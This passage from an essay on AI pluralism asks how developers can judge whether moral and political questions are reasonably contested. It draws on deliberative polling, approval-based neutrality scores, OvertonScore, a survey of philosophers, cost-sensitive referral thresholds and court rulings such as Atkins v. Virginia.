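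Campaigners can influence a silicon sample by publishing text that ends up in the model's training data, even though they can't submit responses to it as they can to a regulator. A model trained on the fake comments about net neutrality, for example, could report an almost even split that never existed among real people. Investigators can check a comment by contacting its supposed sender, but they can't check a language model's percentage this way.

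## Tests that look at reasons and not only at numbers

A headcount can't show whether a minority has good reasons, so a researcher has to learn about the people or their arguments. Several methods collect some of this information, but most were designed for other purposes, so an AI developer would have to adapt them.

### How a deliberative poll works

Many people who answer a poll have hardly thought about the question. According to Colorado Politics (2026), James Fishkin began developing the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to improve on this, and ran the first one in the United Kingdom in 1994. It shows what people think after they have had time, information and somebody to argue with:

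1. The organisers draw a random sample of the population, which answers a questionnaire as in an ordinary poll.
2. Everyone receives briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory committee whose members hold different views checks them for accuracy and balance.
3. The sample meets, usually for a long weekend, and splits at random into small groups. Moderators try to cover the arguments on both sides without revealing their own opinions.
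4. Each group agrees on questions and puts them to panels of experts who disagree with one another.
5. Everyone answers the questionnaire again in private.

The groups don't vote or try to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to conform. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without attending, so the researchers can allow for changes that would have happened anyway.

When researchers studied the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Posting people the briefing materials would be cheaper than holding a full deliberative poll, but it probably wouldn't be an adequate substitute.

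### What changed over a weekend in Dallas

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with a control group of 844. Participants rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarised, because many Democrats and many Republicans chose opposite ends of the scale and most members of each party leaned towards their party's end.

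The table gives average ratings before and after the event for seven of the 26.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Enrol everyone in Medicare | 7.39 → 6.41 | 3.48 → 3.04 | 3.91 → 3.37 |
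| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |
| Expand oil and gas production | 3.88 → 3.21 | 6.95 → 6.47 | 3.07 → 3.26 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

On 19 of the 26 proposals, the parties moved significantly closer together or ended up on the same side. On the other seven, including the last four in the table, any change in the gap was small enough to be due to chance. No gap disappeared, and the smallest remaining one was 1.79 points, on visas for low-skilled workers.

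Members of both parties changed their minds, on different subjects. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65 to 34 per cent. Democratic support for the savings bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent, and Democrats expressed concern about the cost of several such proposals. If the organisers had favoured one party, we would expect most opinion to shift towards that party.

The gap between the parties can shrink while disagreement within one of them grows. The share of Republicans who wanted undocumented immigrants to return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 per cent before the event to 40 per cent after it. If all the other Republicans opposed the idea, the party went from fairly united to almost evenly split, and its normalised contention rose from 0.66 to 0.96.

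Fishkin and colleagues also found that people who began at 0 or 10 moved towards the other side on all 26 proposals. Someone at the end of a scale can only stay put or move inwards, so the comparison with the control group is better evidence. Its members faced the same limit and moved significantly less. Stanford CDDRL's *New National Deliberative Poll Shows Bipartisan Support for Polarizing Issues* reports many significant moves towards agreement at a later event on voting rules and reform of the Supreme Court.

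### Is the remaining disagreement reasonable?

It is tempting to treat whatever disagreement survives a deliberative poll as reasonable. The argument would go like this:

1. Disagreement that comes from ignorance, or from never having heard the other side, should shrink when people learn the facts and discuss them.
2. The participants learned the facts and discussed them.
3. So the disagreement that remains has some other source, such as different values.
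4. So it is reasonable.

The first three steps are partly convincing. Groups in Dallas could send questions to neutral fact-checkers, and the expert panels would have made it hard to keep repeating a plain falsehood. If a minority's support collapses under these conditions, misinformation was probably part of the reason for that support. A deliberative poll might therefore expose a manufactured controversy even after the campaign has persuaded people, which an ordinary poll can't do.

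The last step doesn't follow, because self-interest and prejudice can also persist after a weekend of discussion. An investor may fully understand the case for taxing capital gains like wages and still oppose it because they would pay more tax. Party loyalty may also persist, as may a factual mistake that nobody in the room challenged.

A disagreement that shrinks may still have been reasonable. Participants may have changed their views partly because they came to like one another. On a scale of warmth from 0 to 100, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats by 14, while the control group's hardly changed. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were undocumented immigrants, and their perspectives came up in discussion. Stories about people one knows can be good evidence of what a policy does to people, but they can also make listeners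 reluctant to seem harsh. Average ratings can't show whether participants were responding to the evidence or trying not to seem harsh.

Some of the changes also faded, as Fishkin and colleagues mention in a footnote, though they found large differences in how participants intended to vote more than a year later. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) assumes that people ultimately went back to their old views. Because they also went back to their usual friends and news, this doesn't prove that their opinions in Dallas were less considered, and a developer would have to decide which opinions to count.

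Deliberative polling is also hard to use for finding out whether a question is open, because the organisers have to assume that it is. A poll on *Should slavery be legal?* would need a pamphlet with the best case for slavery and an expert willing to defend it, and holding the event would itself be false balance. The method is safer for questions such as assisted dying, where other evidence already shows a serious dispute. None of the 47 proposals in Dallas was about the end of life, so they are a poor basis for predicting how much deliberation would reduce that disagreement.

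Researchers could learn more about reasonableness by checking whether the individual participants who learned most still disagreed, and whether each could state the other side's case in words its supporters would accept. A split among people who had learned the most and could state the opposing case would be much stronger evidence of reasonable disagreement than a gap between party averages.

### Approval from both sides

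Another approach is to show people an answer that includes their opponents' arguments and ask them to rate it. Stray and colleagues use such ratings to define political neutrality as "maximum equal approval". Suppose one answer gets an approval score of 0.9 from supporters of a policy and 0.5 from opponents, another gets 0.7 from both, and a third gets 0.6 from both. The third is ruled out because the second pleases both sides more. The other two are on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no available answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the most equal scores, here the second.

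The researchers tested the idea on 20 divisive American issues, with 200 questions adapted from Reddit posts. Five AI models answered each question in their usual way. One of them, GPT 5.4, also wrote an answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph for each side. The dataset, PARETO, contains ratings by 7,434 people. Each person gave their position on four issues and rated one answer on each without knowing which model wrote it.

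| Answer by GPT 5.4 | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Usual | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two sides approved of the balanced answer about equally, and it came out as the neutral one on 60 per cent of the issues. Each side's approval of the balanced answer was only 0.06 lower than for an answer that took its own side.

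Stray and colleagues suggest using this loss of approval to measure how controversial an issue is. On abortion, approval fell by 26 per cent among conservatives, defined here as people who think abortion should be illegal in all or most cases. On moving police funding to social services, it fell by 14 per cent among liberals. The researchers attribute these large drops to people disliking that the other side was included at all. One participant complained that on school vouchers "there are not two sides of this coin".

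Unlike a headcount, this measure shows whether people will tolerate a hearing for their opponents. But a large loss shows only that people consider a question closed, which may be because it is settled or because they are certain of their side in a bitter dispute. The loss would probably be larger for slavery than for abortion, even though hardly anyone disputes that slavery should be illegal, because nearly everyone would object to a balanced answer. Stray and colleagues chose only divisive issues, so their data can't show how the measure works on settled ones.

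A small loss on both sides may be more informative. If opponents of assisted dying don't mind reading a paragraph in favour of it, and supporters don't mind one against, each side seems to accept that the other has a case, which is close to what reasonable disagreement means. Stray and colleagues also asked whether each answer was fair. On average, agreement that it was fair fell by no more than 2 per cent when the answer included the other side. Evidently some people who would rather read their own side's arguments still accept that the other side's should be included.

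Stray and colleagues acknowledge that approval isn't a test of truth. They expect people to give lower ratings to misleading arguments from the other side, which would push answers towards accuracy, but they leave that for later research. They also found that approval, fairness and the other ratings rose and fell together. An answer's tone could therefore affect all of them, and both sides might approve of an answer because it is polite.

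### How many supporters earn a position a place

Anyone who writes a balanced answer has to decide which sides to include. Stray and colleagues assumed two sides per issue in their study but propose a more general rule from the theory of fair representation. If there are n people and an answer has room for k positions, any group of at least n/k people with sufficiently similar views should have its position represented. A method called proportionally representative clustering can pick k positions that cover every such group.

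With 1,000 people, the threshold depends on k as follows:

| Positions in the answer (k) | People needed (n/k) | Share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 50% |
| 3 | 334 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 200 | 20% |
| 20 | 50 | 5% |

Suppose 1,000 people split 60 to 40 on assisted dying. An answer with room for two positions doesn't have to include the minority, because its 400 people fall short of the 500 the rule requires. If the answer has room for three positions, the threshold drops below 400 and the minority must be included. The rule is only a minimum, so an answer may include smaller groups, but the guarantee depends on how long the answer can be, which is an odd basis for deciding whether a moral question is open.

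Stray and colleagues describe their rule as "representing people, not ideas". A position qualifies if enough people hold it, however good or bad the argument for it. They prefer this partly because otherwise someone has to decide which arguments are plausible. They also argue that a dangerous idea is no longer fringe once enough people believe it to create a recognisable controversy, and that a faction shut out of democratic debate is likely to attack democracy itself. They would make exceptions, such as for incitement to imminent violence.

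The objection to the rule is that a reader who wants to know whether a question is open needs to hear the good arguments, and these don't always have many supporters. In the United States of 1830, about 2 million of nearly 13 million people were enslaved. If the rule had counted them, and they had all formed one group with the abolitionists, an answer with room for seven positions would have had to represent them, but one with room for two or three could have left them out. If the rule had counted only voters, even seven places would probably not have been enough to guarantee the abolitionists one. The rule would also require an answer with room for five positions to include a view held by a fifth of the population, even if a campaign had spread it.

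Counting people and assessing ideas serve different purposes. A citizen who wants to know what fellow voters think should hear about every large group, including those with poor arguments. Someone deciding what to believe benefits more from hearing the strongest case on each side, even if few people make it. Stray and colleagues' rule suits the citizen, and OpenAI's requirement to consider a view's acceptance as well as the evidence for it is meant to serve both.

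### Counting the perspectives in an answer

The Overton window is the range of views that a society treats as acceptable in public debate. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed that a model could answer a question with the whole spectrum of reasonable responses, and called this Overton pluralism. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) turned the proposal into a score in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*.

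The OvertonScore is the average share of viewpoints that an answer represents, taken over many questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six viewpoints among the participants, so an answer that represented two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. A second version of the score weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it. If 61 per cent of people held one of those two views and 5 per cent held the other, the same answer would score 0.66.

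To find the viewpoints, the researchers recruited 1,208 Americans and gave each of them three of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each one. Participants wrote a short statement of their own view and voted on at least ten statements by others. They also rated how well answers from eight AI models represented them. A program then grouped people who had voted alike. Each group counted as a viewpoint, and an answer counted as representing that viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4 out of 5.

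After adjusting for question difficulty, the models scored between 0.35 and 0.42. Even combined, the answers from all eight models scored only 0.69. These models are now old, but the low scores are also partly due to how the method counts viewpoints.

The method doesn't screen out fringe views. Poole-Dayan and colleagues take their definition of a reasonable answer from the *Roadmap*, which accepts an answer if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. A popular view therefore counts as reasonable without any evidence. In practice, the method applies neither half of this definition, because nobody assesses the reasons in the statements and the program could treat a single person as a group.

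The score sometimes gave one person's view as much weight as a view held by dozens. On diversity programmes in hiring and admissions, the participants fell into four groups, and one answer scored 0.25 for representing a group with 1.7 per cent of them, which is one person out of about 60. On gay conversion therapy there were 13 groups, and an answer that represented two of them, with 82 per cent of the participants between them, scored only 0.15. The other 11 groups must have contained about 11 people altogether. Some of these people may have had an unusual and thoughtful position, and others may have voted carelessly.

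The number of groups is therefore a poor measure of how contested a question is. The weighted version reduces the influence of lone dissenters, but only by counting people again. The researchers also left out political questions on which people nearly agreed, so they didn't test whether the method would find one viewpoint or a dozen on a settled question.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this research, points out that a model can improve its coverage by adding views, including unsupported ones. It recommends a second measure, validity, which is the share of the views in an answer that people support or find defensible. If people hold four defensible views on assisted dying and a model lists those four along with four unsupported ones, its coverage is 100 per cent but its validity is 50 per cent. Measuring validity would penalise a model that invented a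 case for slavery to look balanced. Someone still has to draw up the list of defensible views, and the survey notes that the result depends on who does it and how they handle their own disagreements.

A high OvertonScore doesn't guarantee that an answer will seem neutral. Models with higher scores tended to strike people as more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. Only seven models were compared, so chance could easily produce a correlation of that size. The range of views a model covers may also depend on the user. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026), which takes its perspectives from online discussions, found that models left out more of these perspectives after a user revealed a belief.

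### What philosophers think

Anyone applying the epistemic standard could ask the people who study moral arguments for a living. In late 2020, the PhilPapers Survey put up to 100 questions to 7,685 academic philosophers, of whom 1,785 finished it. The moral questions included these:

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is abortion permissible in the first three months? | 81.7% | 13.1% |
| Is capital punishment permissible? | 17.7% | 75.1% |
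| Is human genetic engineering permissible? | 64.2% | 19.5% |
| Is it permissible to eat meat? | 48.0% | 44.9% |
| Should you push a man off a bridge to save five others? | 22.0% | 56.0% |

The remaining philosophers gave other answers, such as that the question was unclear or had no single answer.

Philosophers agree much more about abortion than the American public does. Normalised contention is 0.43 among philosophers and 0.80 among the public in Gallup's 2026 poll, although the questions differ somewhat because the philosophers considered only early abortions. Philosophers are almost evenly split on eating meat, but only about one American in twenty is vegetarian or vegan. A developer who relied on public arguments or eating habits could easily miss the dispute over meat.

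In the survey, 70.2 per cent of the philosophers who answered said that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. The survey had no questions about assisted dying or slavery.

### Should ethicists count as experts?

The case for counting ethicists as experts is that they know the arguments. A philosopher who rejects capital punishment has probably read its best defenders, can spot a fallacy on either side, and may have answered reviewers' objections before publishing. If 13 per cent of such people still think early abortion is wrong, their dissent is harder to attribute to ignorance than the same level of dissent in a random sample. A survey of philosophers also detects disputes that most people have never considered.

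One reason for doubt is that philosophers' judgements about particular cases are less stable than their training might suggest. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) gave philosophers and other people the same moral puzzles in different orders. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as everyone else's, and changed which general principles they later endorsed. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), they also varied the wording, and made some participants wait and consider other ways of describing the case. Philosophers were no less affected than other academics, and the delay didn't reduce the effects.

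These results weaken the expertise defence. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that early experiments had found such effects only in people without philosophical training, so philosophers could reply that their own intuitions were more reliable. Later work found that ethicists have a slight advantage over other people, though some biases still affect them. But the experiments mostly test reactions to short, artificial cases, and someone who is easily swayed by the order of two trolley problems can still be very good at finding the flaw in a published argument.

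Agreement among philosophers may also reflect who becomes a philosopher. About four in five survey respondents were men, and more than half worked in the United States. Two-thirds accepted or leaned towards atheism, and 19 per cent accepted or leaned towards belief in God. Religion affects many people's views on abortion and assisted dying, so a more religious profession might have split differently after reading the same arguments. The survey also included philosophers who specialise in logic or physics, whose views on abortion may be no better informed than those of other educated people.

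Philosophers may be more useful for judging arguments than for voting on the answer. A developer could give each philosopher the best case against their own view on assisted dying and ask whether a competent, informed person could accept it. If most supporters and most opponents said yes, that would be direct evidence of reasonable disagreement, even if one side heavily outnumbered the other. The panel would need religious and secular members, and people with experience of disability or terminal illness, because a group whose members all overlook the same considerations can sincerely see no merit in the opposing case.

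## From a measurement to a decision

Suppose a developer uses polls, annotators' explanations and the opinions of a mixed panel to estimate a 30 per cent chance that a question is reasonably contested. That figure alone doesn't determine what a model should do, because bothering people with a settled question and wrongly settling a contested one can do very different amounts of harm.

The model can answer, present several views or refer the question to people. In a conversation, presenting several views often lets the user decide without involving anyone else. A model that scores grant applications for a foundation can't do this, because it must give each application a single number. It can either decide for itself how to value a campaign for assisted dying or ask the foundation's staff. The company that makes a model can also refer a question once for all its users by asking a panel how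 the model should treat it.

### The threshold for referring a question

An AI can settle a value question by answering it, or it can refer the question. Let q be the probability that the question is reasonably contested, C_r the loss from referring a settled question, and C_s the loss from settling a contested one. We assume for now that the right choice causes no loss.

1. If the model answers, it makes a mistake only if the question is open, so the expected cost is q × C_s.
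2. If it refers the question, it makes a mistake only if the question is settled, so the expected cost is (1 − q) × C_r.
3. Referring is cheaper when (1 − q) × C_r is less than q × C_s.
4. Rearranged, this means that the model should refer the question when q is greater than C_r/(C_r + C_s).

The rule is a special case of one that Elkan (2001) derived in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* for any choice between two classes where one mistake is worse than the other. A developer only has to judge how many times worse it is.

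If the foundation thinks that taking a side by accident is nine times as bad as interrupting its staff needlessly, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent. At 30 per cent, the model should ask. Now suppose an assistant is planning a child's birthday party and must decide whether it is fair to give the winner of a game a bigger prize. A wrong guess hardly matters, and the parent is busy. If a needless interruption is four times as bad as a wrong guess, the threshold is 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent, so at 30 per cent the assistant should decide without asking.

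Elkan warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A developer might count the user's lost time as a cost of referring and the same time saved as a benefit of answering. This would count the time twice and push the threshold too high.

Referring an open question also takes somebody's time. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) counts a loss for every referral, whether or not it was needed. In the notation used here, the model should then refer when q is greater than C_r/C_s. For the foundation, the threshold is 11 per cent instead of 10. For the birthday party, the model should never ask, because even the worst mistake would matter less than the time spent asking.

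The threshold for using a panel also depends on how many people ask the question. Referring a question to a panel once costs a company the same however many people later ask it, but the harm from a wrong default grows with every user who hears it. If the panel's cost is equivalent to the harm of telling 10,000 users that a contested question is settled, then with a million users the referral is worthwhile once the chance that the question is contested exceeds about 1 per cent. This is a fairly strong argument for sending popular questions to a panel even when they are probably settled.

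### Thresholds that nobody chose

A model has a threshold in practice even if its company never sets one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight language models to predict decisions in large sets of human data, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. They told each model how accurate a simple prediction rule was, then let it act on its own prediction or escalate the decision to a person. GPT-5-mini was equally likely to act or escalate when the stated accuracy was about 53 per cent. For GPT-5-nano, from the same company, the figure was 91 per cent. For two other models it was over 100 per cent, so they would usually escalate even if they were certain to be right.

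Prompting and training can improve models' decisions about when to escalate. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong decision carried four times the penalty of escalating, and gave it more room to reason, it chose the option with the lower expected penalty in 87 per cent of cases, up from 65 per cent. A small Qwen model made almost no mistakes after training on worked examples of the calculation. But when the prompt didn't state the accuracy, the model made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 per cent.

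For value questions, the hard part is getting a trustworthy probability. The loan data include the lender's decisions, so a researcher can check how often a model is right, but nobody has a similar record of which value questions are reasonably contested.

### Presenting several views as a middle option

In 1970, Chow published a rule for when to abstain from a choice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for yes-or-no questions, in which a program should say yes if the probability of yes is above 1 − c, say no if it is below c, and abstain in between. Here c is the penalty for abstaining as a fraction of the penalty for a mistake.

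A model can present several views instead of abstaining. Suppose that wrongly answering and wrongly referring each carry a penalty of 10, and that presenting several views always carries a penalty of 2. That smaller penalty reflects some false balance if the question is settled, or a delay in getting a decision from the right people if it is open. The model should then answer when q is below 20 per cent, refer when it is above 80 per cent, and present several views in between. If the penalty for presenting several views were above 5, doing so would never be the best choice.

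These costs fit questions that somebody has to act on. A student who only wants to understand the dispute over assisted dying loses nothing by getting several views and has no decision to refer to anyone else.

The developer doesn't need an exact probability to apply such a rule. If c is 0.2, the decision is the same whether the chance that assisted dying is reasonably contested is 85 or 99 per cent. More measurement is worth doing mainly when an estimate is close to a threshold.

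*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two reasons for a program to abstain. The case may be ambiguous, because similar cases have turned out both ways, or it may be novel, so unlike anything in the training data that the program's confidence is unreliable. The question about a dead parent's diary may well be novel to a detector trained on public controversies, so a developer needs a separate check for unfamiliar questions.

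### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose users ask 1,000 value questions, of which 50 are reasonably contested and 950 are settled. A detector that classifies 90 per cent of each kind correctly will flag 45 of the contested questions and 95 of the settled ones. Only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32 per cent, will be correct.

A probability of 32 per cent is above the foundation's threshold but below the birthday planner's. The table shows the total loss from mistakes over all 1,000 questions for each ratio.

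| Policy | Settling an open question is 9 times as bad | Referring a settled question is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 450 | 50 |
| Refer everything | 950 | 3,800 |
| Refer only flagged questions | 140 | 385 |

At the first ratio, using the detector cuts losses by more than two-thirds compared with the next best policy, but at the second, the developer would do better to ignore the detector.

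A detector's test results can be misleading if the mix of questions in the test differs from the mix in use. If half the test questions were contested, 90 per cent of the flags would be correct, or odds of 9 to 1. Elkan shows how to correct such a figure for a new mix. When only one question in 20 is contested, the odds before any flag are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds after a flag are 9 to 19, a 32 per cent chance that the flag is correct. On a service where only 5 questions in 1,000 are contested, that chance drops to about 4 per cent, and the model should answer even under the foundation's rule.

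This correction assumes that only the mix has changed. If the settled questions people ask a chatbot are trickier than those in the test, the detector will raise more false alarms than the formula predicts.

Adding a second detector can help a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two such detectors, each right 90 per cent of the time, would both flag about 40 of the open questions and 9 or 10 of the settled ones, so 81 per cent of the double flags would be correct. But about ten open questions would lack a double flag, compared with five that a single detector misses. If the second detector always makes the same mistakes as the first, the share of correct flags stays at 32 per cent.

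### The four signals compared

The table lists what each signal would probably show for each kind of dissent. The costs are rough and relative because each method's price depends on how many questions and people it involves.

| Signal | Reasonable disagreement | Fringe dissent | Manufactured controversy | Cost and speed | How easy to fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | A stable split, if the panel is large and varied | Often nothing in a small panel, a few votes in a large one | Little, unless the campaign has persuaded annotators | Moderate; days or weeks | Hard to flood, but annotators can let chatbots answer |
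| Probability poll | A large, lasting split | A few per cent, mixed with careless answers | Little, unless the campaign has persuaded the public | High; weeks | Hard |
| Controversy detection | High if people fight in public, otherwise nothing | High if a few people are persistent | High | Low; can run daily | Easy |
| Silicon sample | A split in stated percentages, often too small among simulated respondents | Exaggerated or missing | Whatever split the training text suggests | Very low; minutes or hours | Slow to influence, but hard to check |

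An opt-in poll is cheaper and faster than a probability poll, but much easier to fake. Controversy detection and silicon samples are cheap enough to screen thousands of questions, so a sensible developer would use them to choose which questions to ask people.

### Signals that check each other

An online conflict score can be high even when a probability poll is lopsided, because the poll counts each person once while the detector counts activity. If 97 per cent of a good sample agree but editors fight over the article every week, the fight probably involves a few persistent people, coordinated accounts or a related question, such as whether to remove a slaveholder's statue. Reading some of the posts would usually show which. Even together, the two results can't show that the minority is unreasonable, as the example of the abolitionists makes clear.

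When a poll is divided but there is little conflict online, people may disagree calmly, as many Americans seem to about testing on animals, or they may have no real opinion. If most of them repeat their earlier answers when pollsters ask again, the question still deserves a closer look.

Informed people may also remain divided on a question where the public largely agrees, or at least acts as if it does. Philosophers, for example, disagree about whether it is acceptable to eat meat. Unless they share some obvious bias, their disagreement is a good reason to treat the question as open despite the public's apparent agreement.

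Some other combinations look like confirmation, but both methods share the same error. A silicon sample and a detector trained on Wikipedia both depend on what people publish, so both will miss the views of prisoners and people with dementia. Annotators who secretly use a chatbot will tend to agree with a silicon sample from a similar model. An opt-in poll and an annotation project may recruit from the same platform and include the same bogus respondents.

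Even all four signals can share an error after a successful persuasion campaign, because the people it persuaded will answer polls, label texts and argue online, and new models will learn from what they write.

### Counting states in *Atkins v. Virginia*

Courts have faced this problem for decades, because some legal rules make the answer to a moral question depend partly on what a society accepts. The U.S. Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", and judges interpret the phrase by current standards of decency. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a state could execute people with intellectual disabilities. Daryl Atkins, whose IQ one psychologist had measured at 59, had robbed and killed an airman, and a Virginia jury had sentenced him to death.

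In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled, by six votes to three, that executing people with intellectual disabilities was unconstitutional. The justices first looked for a national consensus, then asked whether they had any reason to disagree with it. Their main evidence was a count of state laws. In 1989, when only two states with the death penalty exempted people with intellectual disabilities, the court had found no consensus. By 2002, 18 did. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, put less weight on the number than on "the consistency of the direction of change".

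The dissenters counted the same laws differently. Antonin Scalia pointed out that the 18 states were only 47 per cent of the 38 that had the death penalty. If the 12 states without it also count as opposing these executions, the share is 30 out of 50, or 60 per cent. Scalia also noted that 11 of the 18 laws applied only to future cases, which left seven states, or 18 per cent, that rejected all such executions. The 18 states had 44 per cent of the people living in death-penalty states. Each figure is correct for some definition of the population and the position, but only the 60 per cent figure is a majority.

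Scalia also objected to the argument from direction, because every death-penalty state had allowed these executions 14 years earlier and the laws could hardly have changed in any other direction. This is a fair point, but it doesn't explain why so many legislatures changed their laws at all.

In a footnote, the majority also cited professional bodies, religious groups, foreign opinion and polls, while conceding that these were "by no means dispositive". Chief Justice William Rehnquist thought only laws and jury decisions were proper evidence. He also found that none of the 27 polls disclosed its target population or sampling method. Most asked about all offenders with intellectual disabilities as a group, so they could not identify people who would accept an execution in rare cases. Rehnquist wanted the pollsters to testify at a trial, where lawyers could cross-examine them.

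These are good objections to any one of the polls. Still, all 27 polls, conducted by various organisations between 1986 and 2001, found a majority leaning against such executions. Bad sampling would have to bias them all in the same direction to produce that result. A shared fault in the questions is more plausible, but three of the polls let people answer that such executions could be right depending on the circumstances, and between 56 and 65 per cent still rejected them. The polls therefore support the claim that most Americans disapproved, but they are weaker evidence of a consensus, which is a stricter standard.

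The ruling left states to define intellectual disability, and many used an IQ of about 70 as the cutoff. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that Florida could not apply a strict cutoff while ignoring the test's margin of error. Joseph Smith, a prisoner in Alabama, had scores of 75, 74, 72, 78 and 74, and given the margin of error, the lowest could mean a true IQ of 69. Lower courts also considered his everyday abilities and found him intellectually disabled. In May 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal without ruling on the merits. PBS's *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* reported that four justices dissented.

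Sotomayor (2026), in an opinion supporting the dismissal, quoted the court's earlier remark that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number". Reasonable disagreement could be described the same way, and developers could copy the procedure: when a measurement falls within its margin of error of a threshold, they should look for another kind of evidence before applying the rule. Clarence Thomas, dissenting, argued that the legal rule had produced only confusion and that the court should overrule *Atkins* altogether.

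### Deferring to Ireland in *A, B and C*

In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by three women who had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions. Irish law allowed abortion only if the woman's life was at risk. The first two women, who had wanted abortions for reasons of health or well-being, argued that the ban violated their right to respect for private life.

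The court normally allows governments some leeway on sensitive moral questions, but less when most European countries agree. Of the 47 countries under its authority, it found that about 40 would have allowed the first woman an abortion on grounds of health and well-being, and about 35 would have allowed the second woman one on grounds of well-being. Only three had stricter laws than Ireland. The judges called this a consensus among a substantial majority of states, but most of them still voted to let the Irish ban stand.

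Their main reason was that European countries had not agreed on when life begins. They reasoned that because the rights of the woman and the foetus are linked, a state with leeway over the foetus's rights must also have leeway over how to balance them against the woman's. They also took into account that Irish women could lawfully travel abroad for an abortion.

Six judges disagreed. In *Case of A, B and C v. Ireland*, Rozakis, Tulkens and colleagues (2010) replied that the court had to decide how to weigh a foetus's interests against a woman's, not when life begins, and that European states largely agreed on how to weigh them. The six judges called it "a real and dangerous new departure" to let a nation's deep moral views override a European consensus. Both groups of judges had the same figures, but the majority looked for agreement on an underlying philosophical question, while the dissenters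 looked for agreement on what the law should permit.

The choice of evidence about Irish opinion mattered too. The majority relied on a 1983 referendum in which about two-thirds of voters voted to put the right to life of the unborn into the constitution. The women cited more recent polls, including one from 2007 in which 43 per cent agreed that a woman should have a right to an abortion if she thought it in her best interests, and 51 per cent disagreed. The court found such "limited opinion polls" insufficient to show that Irish opinion had changed.

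In May 2018, 66.4 per cent of Irish voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban, according to DW's *Ireland votes to overturn abortion ban* (2018). Normalised contention was about 0.89 in both referendums, although the majority had changed sides. The second vote shows the risk of relying on a measurement that was already 27 years old in 2010, though it doesn't prove that the court was wrong about Irish opinion that year.

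Legal scholars disagree about this way of deciding cases. *A, B & C v Ireland*, a commentary on the judgment, reports the criticism that the court identifies European consensus without much rigour. But both courts published their counts, reasons and dissents, so outsiders can redo the calculation. An AI company that trains a model to treat a question as settled could publish its own counts, reasons and internal objections.

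### Who should choose the population, threshold and review date

For a question about what the law should be, the natural population is everyone who has to live under that law, including those who can't vote. This is a better default than the population of the country the user is in, since a Nigerian student in Stockholm may be asking about Nigerian law. A personal question, like the one about the diary, has no jurisdiction, so the developer could report results for several populations without choosing among them. Whoever does choose a population should do so before seeing the results. Otherwise they can pick the denominator that gives the answer they want, as each side in *Atkins* could have done.

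The company is poorly placed to set the threshold alone. It loses customers if its model keeps referring easy questions, but if the model settles a question that is still open, the harm falls largely on people whose view disappears from the answers. The company therefore has a reason to set the threshold too high. Fear of bad publicity may make it more careful with famous disputes such as abortion, but not with obscure ones.

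An elected legislature would have more authority, but a government could use the power to make models treat its own policies as settled. A randomly chosen group of citizens who hear both sides has less to gain from doing that. Ireland used a citizens' assembly before its 2018 abortion referendum, and Amnesty International Ireland (2018) praised the process for giving people space to review facts and evidence. Amnesty had campaigned to repeal the country's abortion ban, and the assembly supported repeal, so campaigners on the losing side might have described the process less warmly.

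Any such group would still be answering a value question: how bad it is to settle an open question compared with referring a settled one. Asking another group whether that question is contested would raise the same problem again. A more practical remedy is to publish the estimated probability that a question is contested separately from the judgement of how bad each error is. If the estimate is 30 per cent, anyone who thinks settling an open question is more than 7/3 times as bad as referring a settled one would refer this one. Critics can then dispute the judgement without repeating the measurement.

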